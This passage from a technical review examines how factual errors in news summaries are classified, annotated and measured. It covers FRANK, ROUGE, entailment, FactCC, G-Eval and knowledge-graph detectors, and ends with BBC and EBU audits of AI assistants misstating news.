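None of these studies gives separate rates for wrong people, wrong roles and wrong dates. The closest is FRANK, a collection of human judgements that Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) present in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They selected 250 articles from each of the two datasets and used summaries from five systems for CNN/Daily Mail and four for XSum, which gave 2,250 summaries containing 4,942 sentences.

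Three crowd workers judged each sentence in the context of the whole summary. They decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose a type for each error. In FRANK, "factual" means supported by the article, so a true statement that the article doesn't support still counts as an error. Workers had to complete a tutorial and score above 85% on a test. The researchers also added altered sentences to the task and blocked workers who caught fewer than half of them.

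Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the types with a short text about vaccines. It says that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready by the end of the year. The last two columns of the table show what share of the faulty summaries contained each type. Each share is an average of the published figures for the separate systems, with more weight given to systems that had more faulty summaries.

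| Type of error | Example | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | 45% | 27% |
| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 11% | 40% |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | 8% | 17% |
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | 8% | 12% |
| Coreference | "They" appears with nobody for it to refer to | 22% | Under 1% |
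| Discourse link | Human trials come before the DNA sequencing | 5% | Under 1% |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a meaning | 20% | 5% |

A summary can contain several errors, so a column can add up to more than 100%. On CNN/Daily Mail, 43% of summaries were faulty, compared with 92% on XSum. Among all summaries, faulty or not, about one in five on CNN/Daily Mail and one in four on XSum had an entity error. Out-of-article errors affected about 5% on CNN/Daily Mail and 37% on XSum.

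Naming the wrong person is usually an entity error if the name comes from the article. The summary in which Andy Murray beat Bedene instead of Dominic Thiem is a clear example. If the name appears nowhere in the article, as with "Nigel" Goldsmith, a worker could reasonably choose the out-of-article type.

Wrong roles are harder to classify. A summary that gives one person's office to another contains an entity error, because that type covers wrong attributes as well as wrong names. A role that the article never mentions fits better under out-of-article errors.

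FRANK also splits wrong dates between two categories. Giving the oldest woman's date of birth as her date of death is a circumstance error, while an invented year is an out-of-article error. Circumstance errors also include wrong places and wrong accounts of how something happened. The 17% for XSum is therefore not a rate of wrong dates, and FRANK cannot provide one.

The counts still fit the expectation that added facts would help more on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail, where the main problems are confused names, unclear pronouns and broken grammar. Wikidata might help a system state a minister's office correctly, but it can't fix an unclear pronoun, and it is unlikely to record which of two people made a remark yesterday.

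Pre-training reduced errors much more on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, a basic encoder-decoder made errors in 75% of its summaries, while BART and BERTSum, which both use pre-training, each made errors in about a quarter. On XSum, even the best system, BertS2S, made errors in 84% of its summaries. Part of the gap between the two datasets exists because FRANK counts added information as an error even when it is true.

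### How far checkers agree

Two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same summary. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If two checkers each called 90% of summaries faulty at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Two checkers who each called 90% faulty and agreed 91% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.5.

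*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement among experts and untrained crowd workers on four datasets, one of them the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The table lists its results with those of the other studies.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Three trained annotators | Faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, word by word | 0.67 to 0.73 |
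| Maynez and colleagues | Three trained annotators | Whether the summary was true | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Three trained crowd workers | Whether the article supported a sentence | 0.58 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Three trained crowd workers | Type of error | 0.39 |
| Cao and Wang | Two experienced annotators | Marked errors | 0.35 on XSum, 0.45 on CNN/Daily Mail |
| Akani and colleagues | Three annotators | Entities on CNN/Daily Mail | At least 0.63 per pair |
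| Nahum and colleagues | Two experts | Consistency, before and after discussion | 0.49, then 0.85 |
| Nahum and colleagues | Untrained crowd workers | Consistency | 0.07 |

The rows use different units, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between trained and untrained crowd workers is too large to dismiss for that reason. Pagnoni and colleagues also compared their workers' majority verdicts with an expert's and got a kappa of 0.86, so training crowd workers and taking a majority vote can bring their verdicts close to an expert's.

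Annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues agreed more about whether a summary was true than about whether it was faithful to the article, possibly because everyone can find the same evidence by searching, but readers differ in how much they are willing to infer from an article. Faithfulness seems harder to judge when the summary's wording departs further from the article's. Durmus and colleagues found that 70% to 72% of workers agreed with the majority on XSum sentences, compared with 76% to 95% on CNN/Daily Mail.

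People have particular trouble naming the type of error. In FRANK, workers often confused predicate and circumstance errors with out-of-article errors, so their labels don't reliably separate misplaced dates from invented ones. They also overlooked pronouns with nothing to refer to. When two workers marked such an error, the third usually saw no error. Anyone who has just read the article knows who "he" is and may not notice that the name is missing from the summary.

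### One vote, two votes or three

With three annotators, the voting rule can change the result as much as the choice of system. Suppose each annotator independently notices a real error 80% of the time and wrongly flags an accurate summary 10% of the time.

- If all three must agree, they catch 51% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flag 0.1% of the sound ones.
- If two are enough, they catch 90% and wrongly flag 3%.
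- If one is enough, they catch 99% and wrongly flag 27%.

The figures from Maynez and colleagues show a similar spread. Under their unanimous rule, about 1,531 of the 2,000 system summaries (77%) contained a hallucination. Yet 1,869 (93%) were checked for truth, apparently because a mark from any one annotator was enough to send a summary to that check. The unanimous rule made the systems look more faithful, but it lowered their scores in the check for truth, because one annotator's doubt could stop a hallucinated summary from counting as true.

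*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) later used a different rule to convert the marks into yes-or-no labels for a benchmark of six datasets. Under that rule, 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries counted as consistent with their articles, compared with 23.4% under the unanimous rule.

Some of the labels also seem to be wrong. Nahum and colleagues had several language models relabel 160 of these summaries with yes-or-no labels. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the case without seeing either answer. They concluded that 16.9% of the original labels were wrong. Their method would miss any mistake that the models and the original annotators shared. But only about a tenth of the summaries in this version counted as consistent, so some of the "wrong" labels may come from the strict conversion rather than careless reading.

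### Facts that no search can settle

Sometimes a checker can't tell whether a claim is true, such as when a summary says that a local defendant is 25 and neither the article nor any website gives an age. Annotators for *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* labelled such details non-factual. Cao and Wang had them marked as extrinsic errors, the same label used for details that Wikipedia disproves.

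Treating unconfirmable details as "non-factual" is sensible for a newsroom, which should not publish them, but it inflates the count of false statements by an unknown amount. The 421 "non-factual" details in BART's summaries include both disproved and unproven ones. The inflation is probably largest in crime and local news, where the people involved have no public biography, and smallest for national politicians.

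### Cost and small samples

Careful checking takes a lot of reading. Maynez and colleagues needed 7,500 judgements for faithfulness and 5,607 for truth, for 500 short articles. Laban and colleagues point out that researchers often save time by having annotators judge several summaries of the same article. They also cite earlier work that needed as many as eight annotators to reach high agreement, although most datasets use three. Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from language models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones, which explains the appeal of automatic checks.

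Checking summaries by hand is expensive, so samples are small, and a study's published size can overstate the data behind a particular figure. Pagnoni and colleagues report that 23.8% of BART's summaries contained errors, but no count out of 250 summaries gives that rate, since 59 would be 23.6% and 60 would be 24.0%. All their error rates by system fit totals of 147 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 98 XSum articles. The breakdown by type therefore appears to cover only about half of the articles they collected.

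A small comparison can give different results depending on who checks the summaries, as a test by Akani and colleagues shows. Their method chooses, from many candidate summaries, one with as few names as possible that are missing from the article. Two annotators compared its choices with ordinary BART summaries for ten XSum articles, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.38). One found that the share of correctly used names rose from 49% to 60%, while the other found 61% for both. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 49% for ordinary BART and 62% for the new method, a larger gain than either had found alone. Sports stories caused much of the disagreement, because the annotators needed outside knowledge to judge the names in them.

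## Automatic scores and what they miss

Most claims that knowledge graphs make summaries more accurate are based on automatic scores, which compare the summary with another text, usually the article or a reference summary. The choice of text largely determines whether adding a true fact from Wikidata raises or lowers the score.

### Counting shared words

Lin, in *ROUGE*, originally defined this measure of shared wording as recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. As *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains, the usual version now also takes into account precision, the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference. For single words, the combined score is

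ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

The first twelve words of the BBC's opening sentence can serve as the reference: "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". If a system writes the same sentence with "Nigel" in place of "Zac", eleven words match. The score is 2 × 11 / (12 + 12) = 0.917, so naming the wrong man lowers the score by only 0.083.

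A correct paraphrase scores much lower. BertS2S's summary, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", shares seven of its eleven words with this reference and scores 0.609. Inserting "2016" would raise that to 0.667, because the reference includes the year. But adding the true words "British politician" to the start of the reference sentence would lower its score from 1 to 0.923, almost as much as the wrong name did.

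ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Both depend on word order. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the summary "the gunman killed police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score, but only 0.33 on ROUGE-2 and 0.5 on ROUGE-L. Neither gives a name more weight than any other word.

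Small ROUGE gains are hard to interpret. In a 23-word summary with a 23-word reference, one extra matching word adds about 4.3 points on the usual 100-point scale. An average gain of one point could therefore come from one extra match in every four or five summaries, and the matching word could be an important one, such as a surname, or a minor one, such as "the".

### Comparing a summary with its article

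One text entails another if a reader who accepted the first would conclude that the second is true. An entailment classifier estimates whether the article entails the summary, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Maynez and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on pairs of single sentences but applied it to whole BBC articles, a mismatch they acknowledge.

The classifier made errors in both directions. It labelled 20.0% of the BBC's own sentences as contradictions, although annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4% of them. It also labelled 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries as entailed, when annotators found only 26.9% faithful. A system can also get a high entailment score just by copying a sentence from the article, so Maynez and colleagues recommend using entailment together with ROUGE.

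FactCC is a classifier built specifically for summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had no large collection of labelled errors, so they made one from CNN/Daily Mail articles:

1. They took a sentence from an article and labelled it consistent.
2. They translated it into another language and back, and labelled the resulting paraphrase consistent too.
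3. They swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed "not", and labelled the result inconsistent.
4. They repeated or deleted random words in some examples, so that the classifier would learn to tolerate clumsy wording.

FactCC takes an article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. It was trained on about a million examples like one that changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

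FactCC's balanced accuracy was 72.7% on 503 hand-labelled examples from CNN/Daily Mail. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent sentences, so guessing would give 50%. On XSum, FactCC reached only 54.1%, compared with 59.9% for a general entailment classifier. Kryściński and colleagues attribute the low XSum score to a lack of training examples that paraphrase several sentences at once. Another likely reason is that the names and numbers swapped in to create training errors all came from the same article, so the training examples didn't include invented names from outside the article, which are common in XSum summaries. A better FactCC score on XSum is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced errors.

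### Agreement with human judgements

Maynez and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare several scores with their annotators' judgments of XSum summaries. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
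| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

BERTScore resembles ROUGE but compares words by meaning, using lists of numbers from BERT. The question-answering score generates questions from the summary and tests whether the article gives the same answers. This score can miss obvious nonsense, such as one system's statement that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the same answer as the summary, "coal".

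Entailment had the highest correlations, but squaring them shows that it accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the faithfulness rankings and 7% in the factuality rankings, compared with about 4% and 2% for ROUGE-1. Every score did worse on factuality, as one would expect, since none of them uses any source beyond the article and the reference.

### Matching entities by identifier

A score can also compare the people, places and organisations named in two texts. Entity linking maps both "Sadiq Khan" and "Mr Khan" to the same Wikidata identifier, Q334155. The score is the share of the summary's identifiers that also occur in the article or the reference.

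Comparing linked entities instead of names can avoid the partial matches that Nan and colleagues accepted, but it depends on the entity linker. If the linker assigns "Nigel Goldsmith" to Zac Goldsmith's entry, the score won't reflect the error. And if a summariser uses the same linker to fetch its facts, the same linking mistake can affect both the summary and the score.

Even perfect linking checks only who or what a summary mentions. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would get full credit for Khan, because the identifier contains no information about the false role.

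### Scoring by a language model

G-Eval uses a large language model as the judge. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task, a definition of the quality to rate, and a list of evaluation steps that the model had written itself. GPT-4 then rated each summary from 1 to 5. Models often give many summaries the same whole number, so G-Eval averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

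score = Σ rating × P(rating)

GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from 20 ratings of each summary. Twelve fives, six fours and two threes, for example, would give a score of 4.5.

On one set of XSum summaries, G-Eval's scores had a correlation of 0.537 with human consistency ratings, compared with 0.259 for FactCC and −0.011 for ROUGE-L. On CNN/Daily Mail, the correlations were 0.685 for G-Eval, 0.484 for FactCC and 0.324 for ROUGE-L. G-Eval's correlation also depended on the model used as the judge, and was only 0.406 on XSum with GPT-3.5.

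GPT-4 also gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average ratings than summaries by freelance writers, even where human judges preferred the writers' work. It could also be too generous. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), it gave every summary from one system full marks for consistency, so those scores could not distinguish the summaries. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that G-Eval's self-written evaluation steps did not always help, whereas asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings brought them consistently closer to human ones. Current models may judge better than GPT-4 did, but a comparison is still risky if the judge also wrote some of the summaries.

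### What happens to a true fact from Wikidata

Suppose a summariser adds a true fact that the article neither states nor implies.

| Score | Compares the summary with | Likely effect of the added fact |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | The reference | Higher if the journalist used the same words, otherwise usually lower |
| Entailment | The article | Lower, because the article does not support the fact |
| FactCC | The article | Should be lower, but the training examples did not cover this case |
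| Entity matching | The article or the reference | Lower if the fact brings in an entity that the other text lacks |
| G-Eval for consistency | The article | Depends on the instructions and on what the model knows |

The instructions for G-Eval could state whether a true fact that is not in the article counts as an error. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark for testing such scores, told its human annotators to count anything not in the article as an error, even if they knew it was true. Without such a rule, a language model may accept an added fact because the fact was in its training data.

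These scores are better for judging corrections, such as changing "Nigel" back to "Zac", than additions. When a summariser adds a birthplace or political party, as its designers intended, its entailment score may fall only because the article doesn't state that fact. A higher ROUGE score on XSum may mean that the summariser supplied background that is in the journalist's summary but not in the article, but it could also come from better wording.

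### Comparing facts instead of words

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, proposed extracting triples from the summary and the reference and comparing those. If the reference gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and the summary gives 1961, ROUGE-1 is 0.83 but their score is 0:

factual accuracy = matching triples / summary triples that the reference can confirm or refute

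The score counts a triple as right or wrong only if the reference summary contains a triple with the same subject and relation. A birthplace from Wikidata therefore doesn't affect the score if the reference gives no birthplace for that person. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) instead compares the summary's triples with the article's, because a reference can leave out important information.

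Goodrich and colleagues used Wikidata to train the program that extracts triples, not as the standard of truth. They matched pairs of entities in Wikipedia articles with relations in Wikidata, which gave them 2.5 million training examples. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 for dates of birth but only 0.58 for occupations. The low score for occupations is a serious weakness for news, where many errors concern people's roles.

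When Goodrich and colleagues swapped dates, places and people in Wikipedia introductions, ROUGE-1 stayed at 97 out of 100, while their triple-based scores fell to between 47 and 65. But on 30 summaries from all Wikipedia categories, their best version had a correlation of 0.453 with human ratings, compared with 0.435 for ROUGE-2. That difference means little with so few summaries, and none of them were of news articles.

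### Teaching a detector with a knowledge graph

Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023), in *FACTKB*, used a knowledge graph to train a detector. They started from the language model RoBERTa and gave it extra training on YAGO, a knowledge graph based on Wikidata. They hid parts of the text and had the model fill them in, using three kinds of exercise:

- **Entity wiki:** the model sees several facts about one entity and fills in a hidden entity or relation.
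- **Evidence extraction:** the model completes a triple using the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article.
- **Knowledge walk:** the model fills gaps in a chain of five linked triples, such as one that leads from a university to its country and then to a continent.

They trained a separate version on each exercise, then fine-tuned all three on human judgements of news summaries. On XSum, the versions reached a balanced accuracy of 76.4% to 77.3%, compared with 62.1% for RoBERTa without the extra training and 71.9% for the best earlier detector. On CNN/Daily Mail, the versions reached 77.3% to 78.3%, compared with 62.5% for RoBERTa and 76.0% for the best earlier detector. The gains were largest for errors about entities and the relations between them.

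This is good evidence that knowledge-graph training helps a model detect errors, but it does not show that the same training helps a model write accurate summaries. FactKB scores a summary using only the summary and the article, without consulting YAGO. Some of its fine-tuning labels, including those from FRANK, also count true statements as errors if the article does not support them. A high FactKB score therefore indicates that the article supports the summary.

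### Separating true additions from false ones

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* tries to identify additions that are true. For each name, date or number in a summary, the method calculates two probabilities:

- the prior, P(entity | rest of the summary)
- the posterior, P(entity | rest of the summary, article)

A BART model given only the summary estimates an entity's prior probability. A second model, fine-tuned to fill in hidden entities using the article, estimates the posterior. If an addition is true, the article should usually raise its probability. For instance, the migrant-crisis article makes "European Commission President" a plausible title for "Mr Juncker". An invented café name should stay improbable with or without the article.

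To classify a new entity, the method finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar features and uses their labels. The features are the two probabilities and whether the entity occurs in the article. The method correctly classified entities as true or false 91.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a rule that treated every entity missing from the article as false. It was hardly better than that rule at deciding whether the article supported an entity (93.1% compared with 92.9%).

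The method did worse on the hardest cases. It found only 56% of the false additions, and only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions really were. It also estimates truth from probability, without looking anything up. An outdated title such as "Vice President Joe Biden" could pass because it appeared often in the model's training data, while a correct but obscure fact could fail. This would unfairly penalise a summariser that uses Wikidata to supply facts the language model has not learned.

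The researchers also used the classifier to train a summariser, penalising it for entities the classifier rated false. The share of entities rated true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, but this share was measured with the same classifier used in training. Two separate scores that compare summaries with the article rose less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Entailment remains central to newer detectors. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses it, and it features heavily in the comparison in *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025). The strongest method in that comparison combined TrueTeacher, a classifier trained on synthetic examples, with GraphEval, which splits a text into triples and checks each one against the article. Together they reached an average balanced accuracy of 78.7% on two sets of CNN/Daily Mail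 summaries, compared with 75.3% for TrueTeacher alone. Adding GraphEval also improved two other classifiers, so checking one fact at a time seems to help. These results don't show how well the detectors find errors in summaries by the latest models.

KEA Explain, the new method in that paper, can check a text against either an article or Wikidata. A language model turns the text into triples, and the program selects the most similar triples from the chosen source. It then groups labels with similar meanings and scores the similarity of the two graphs from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the program flags the text and a language model explains the conflict. In one case, the model explained that a summary dated the game Space Invaders to 1970 instead of the late 1970s.

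In the news tests, KEA Explain used the article and averaged 73.6%. On the larger set, only about 28% of the summaries it flagged were inconsistent. Haskins and Adams also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these test sets, so performance on new articles could be lower.

Haskins and Adams tested the Wikidata version of their program on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained errors. Its F1 score was 0.841, slightly below the roughly 0.844 that flagging every sentence would give. Its balanced accuracy was only 52.3%, which means it recognised about 6% of the accurate sentences as accurate. Two detectors that do not use Wikidata, SelfCheckGPT and AlignScore, had F1 scores of 0.879 and 0.886. Haskins and Adams suspect that their program often failed to find obscure entities in Wikidata and therefore treated true statements as false.

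## How often current models and AI assistants misstate the news

Most of the error rates given so far come from specialist summarisers developed between 2017 and 2022, but people now ask general-purpose assistants about the news. An assistant may summarise text the user supplies, search for articles and answer from those, or answer from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures answers from memory in its AA-Omniscience test. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the test questions it could not answer correctly.

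### Summarising supplied text

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. It uses 11,499 items from five datasets. Only DiverseSumm uses news articles as its source text, and each of its 245 items is a set of articles about the same event. The other datasets use Chinese web novels (CNNSum), research papers to be summarised for general readers (SciNews), recorded scientific talks (VISTA) and European Union laws in 24 languages (EurLexSum). Liu and colleagues point out that the models have probably seen CNN/Daily Mail and XSum in training, which makes those datasets poor tests of current systems.

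Four programs measured the summaries' accuracy: FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore. Each program splits a summary into small claims, gathers evidence, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. SAFE, for example, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own, then runs up to five rounds of Google searches. The score is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports.

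In the main test, the evidence included both the source text and web pages. All four programs scored human summaries higher than the models' summaries, by 4 to 13 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues then turned off the web search, so that only the source text counted. The table shows the average of the four scores for two of the datasets.

| Who wrote the summary | SciNews, paper only | DiverseSumm, articles only |
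|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.9% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.4% | 73.7% |

On SciNews, the human summaries fell from first place to last. These summaries are news articles about the research, and journalists often add background that isn't in the paper. Without web search, the programs counted this background as unsupported. The models stayed closer to the paper, so their scores fell less. With web search, the human score rose to about the same level as on the other datasets.

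That recovery may overstate the journalists' accuracy. Their articles are on the web, so unless the programs excluded them, a search could find the article being checked and treat it as evidence for its own claims. The DiverseSumm scores in the table don't have this problem because the programs used only the supplied articles, and the human summaries still came first in those scores.

About a quarter of the models' claims on DiverseSumm lacked support in the articles, even though the models were instructed not to add information. This seems to be the latest measured rate for leading models on supplied news text. It is only a rough guide, because the four programs that checked the claims can be wrong. They also found no support for 18% of the claims in the human summaries, and some of those are probably false alarms. GPT-5.4 made the decisions for all four programs, and it also ranked first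 among the models on four of the five datasets when summaries were judged only against the source.

These percentages are shares of claims, whereas the older studies mostly counted whole summaries. If each summary made ten claims, and each claim independently had a 75% chance of being supported, about 6% of summaries would have every claim supported. The error rate could also be lower for a single short news story than for a set of articles. On SciNews, language models acting as judges rated human summaries higher for faithfulness, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale when the papers were short and by 0.57 points when they were long.

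Human raters also found the models' summaries less faithful than those written by people. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. On a subset of 24 DiverseSumm items, they scored the original human summaries 0.32 points above the average for the models. The models might have seen those summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues had people write new ones without using AI. These scored 0.38 points above the models. Asking a model to look for mistakes in its draft and revise it only slightly reduced the share of faithfulness comparisons that human summaries won, from 68% to 64% across all five datasets.

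Liu and colleagues also had each model write an abstract for their own paper, which was not yet public. All five models made at least one error, for a total of eight. Gemini changed the name FaStFact to "FactCheck". Claude wrote that the researchers had measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, when they had used the less familiar Krippendorff's alpha. See and colleagues' 2017 system made similar mistakes when it replaced uncommon words with common ones. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 itself had.

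### Apple's false BBC alerts

Apple's notification summaries worked from much shorter texts, condensing several alerts from an app into a line or two on the phone's screen. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple.

Two more false alerts followed in January 2025. One announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only reached the final, which he won later that day. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, apparently because the software misread a story about the Brazilian player João Lucas Reis da Silva. On 16 January, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its software.

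The summaries appeared under the BBC's name, so readers could easily have blamed its journalists. Nobody outside Apple knows how many alerts the software summarised correctly, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. A knowledge graph would have been little help with the alerts about Mangione and Littler, because both were about events from the previous hours or days.

### The BBC's first audit

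An assistant that searches for articles can choose an old or irrelevant one before it starts to write. To find out how often this and other problems occur, the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. It published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*.

The questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", came from topics trending on Google. Each prompt asked the assistant to use BBC News sources where possible, and the BBC lifted the blocks that normally keep these assistants off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists then rated answers in their areas of expertise without knowing which assistant had produced them. For accuracy and several other qualities, they chose between "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially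 mislead a reader.

The journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the answers. That figure counts poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as facts as well as inaccuracies. The published ratings show significant accuracy issues in 100 of 323 answers, or 31%, although the BBC gives the total number of answers as 362. Gemini had the highest rate of accuracy issues, at 46%.

The journalists also found 45 facts, numbers or dates that an assistant had reproduced incorrectly from a BBC article or wrongly attributed to one. According to the BBC, these errors appeared in 19% of the answers that cited its articles.

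Perplexity made one of the clearest errors when asked about Michael Mosley, a broadcaster who died on a Greek island in June 2024. It said he disappeared on Wednesday 30 October and his body was found on Sunday 3 November. The days of the week were right, but the dates were wrong. News stories often give only the day of the week, so the model may have had to supply the rest of the date, as a summariser does when an article leaves out the year.

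Other errors came from relying on outdated articles. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied entirely on a BBC page from 2022 and wrote that First Minister Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a new campaign, although she had left office in 2023. Another answer described Rishi Sunak as still in office. The BBC notes that in such cases the assistants had accurately summarised statements that had once been correct.

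### The international audit

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the same four assistants. The questions came from real searches, and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers.

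The rating scale was nearly the same as before. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it. Project teams then reviewed every significant issue a journalist had reported. This should have removed many false alarms, but it would not have caught errors the journalist had missed.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 20% had a significant issue with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. The first four columns of figures below are calculated from the published counts and leave out the separate rating for quotations.

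| Assistant | Significant inaccuracies | Minor inaccuracies | Completely accurate | Don't know | Any significant issue, including sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 32% | 47% | 2% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 27% | 53% | 1% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 36% | 48% | 2% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 29% | 54% | 1% | 30% |
| All four | 17% | 31% | 50% | 2% | 45% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with significant inaccuracies outside quotations. Its main problem was sourcing, which journalists rated as a significant issue in 72% of its answers, for example because an answer provided no links or the cited page did not support the claim. The 45% figure combines sourcing problems with false statements, so it overstates how many answers get the news wrong. For false statements, 17% or 20% is the better figure, and about half of the answers had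 no inaccuracies outside quotations.

The error rate also depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The rate was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup and 14% for where Elon Musk is from. Wikidata typically stores facts such as a person's birthplace well, so these results suggest that a knowledge graph would be most reliable where assistants already make the fewest mistakes. A death toll that changes every day is harder because the database may be out of date between edits.

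### Wrong office-holders

Questions about who holds an office are an important exception, because the answers are simple but change. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time of the audit. When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer. One of Copilot's answers named Francis and also gave the date of his death.

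ChatGPT also referred to Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left those posts. Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's justice minister after he had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results instead of those from May 2025.

Some of these errors may come from old articles and others from what the model learned in training. In May 2025, several months after Trump's second term had begun, Gemini described it as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information. PEGASUS made a similar error when it produced the outdated "Vice President Joe Biden" from an article about President Biden.

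A current Wikidata entry could supply the right name in each of these cases. But Copilot's answer about the pope contained the fact needed to correct it, and Gemini's source was up to date, so supplying the fact may not be enough.

Assistants can also attribute real quotations to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Checking the answer against the article more closely would catch a misattributed quotation, but Wikidata would rarely help.

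The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, or about 0.5%. The refusal rate in the BBC's first audit was 3%. Journalists also complained that the assistants sounded confident whether or not they were right.

### Limits of the audits

The EBU and BBC compared the BBC's own results from the two audits to see whether the assistants had improved. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in accuracy issues could easily be due to chance with 323 published accuracy ratings in the first audit and 237 answers in the second, even if every answer were independent of the others.

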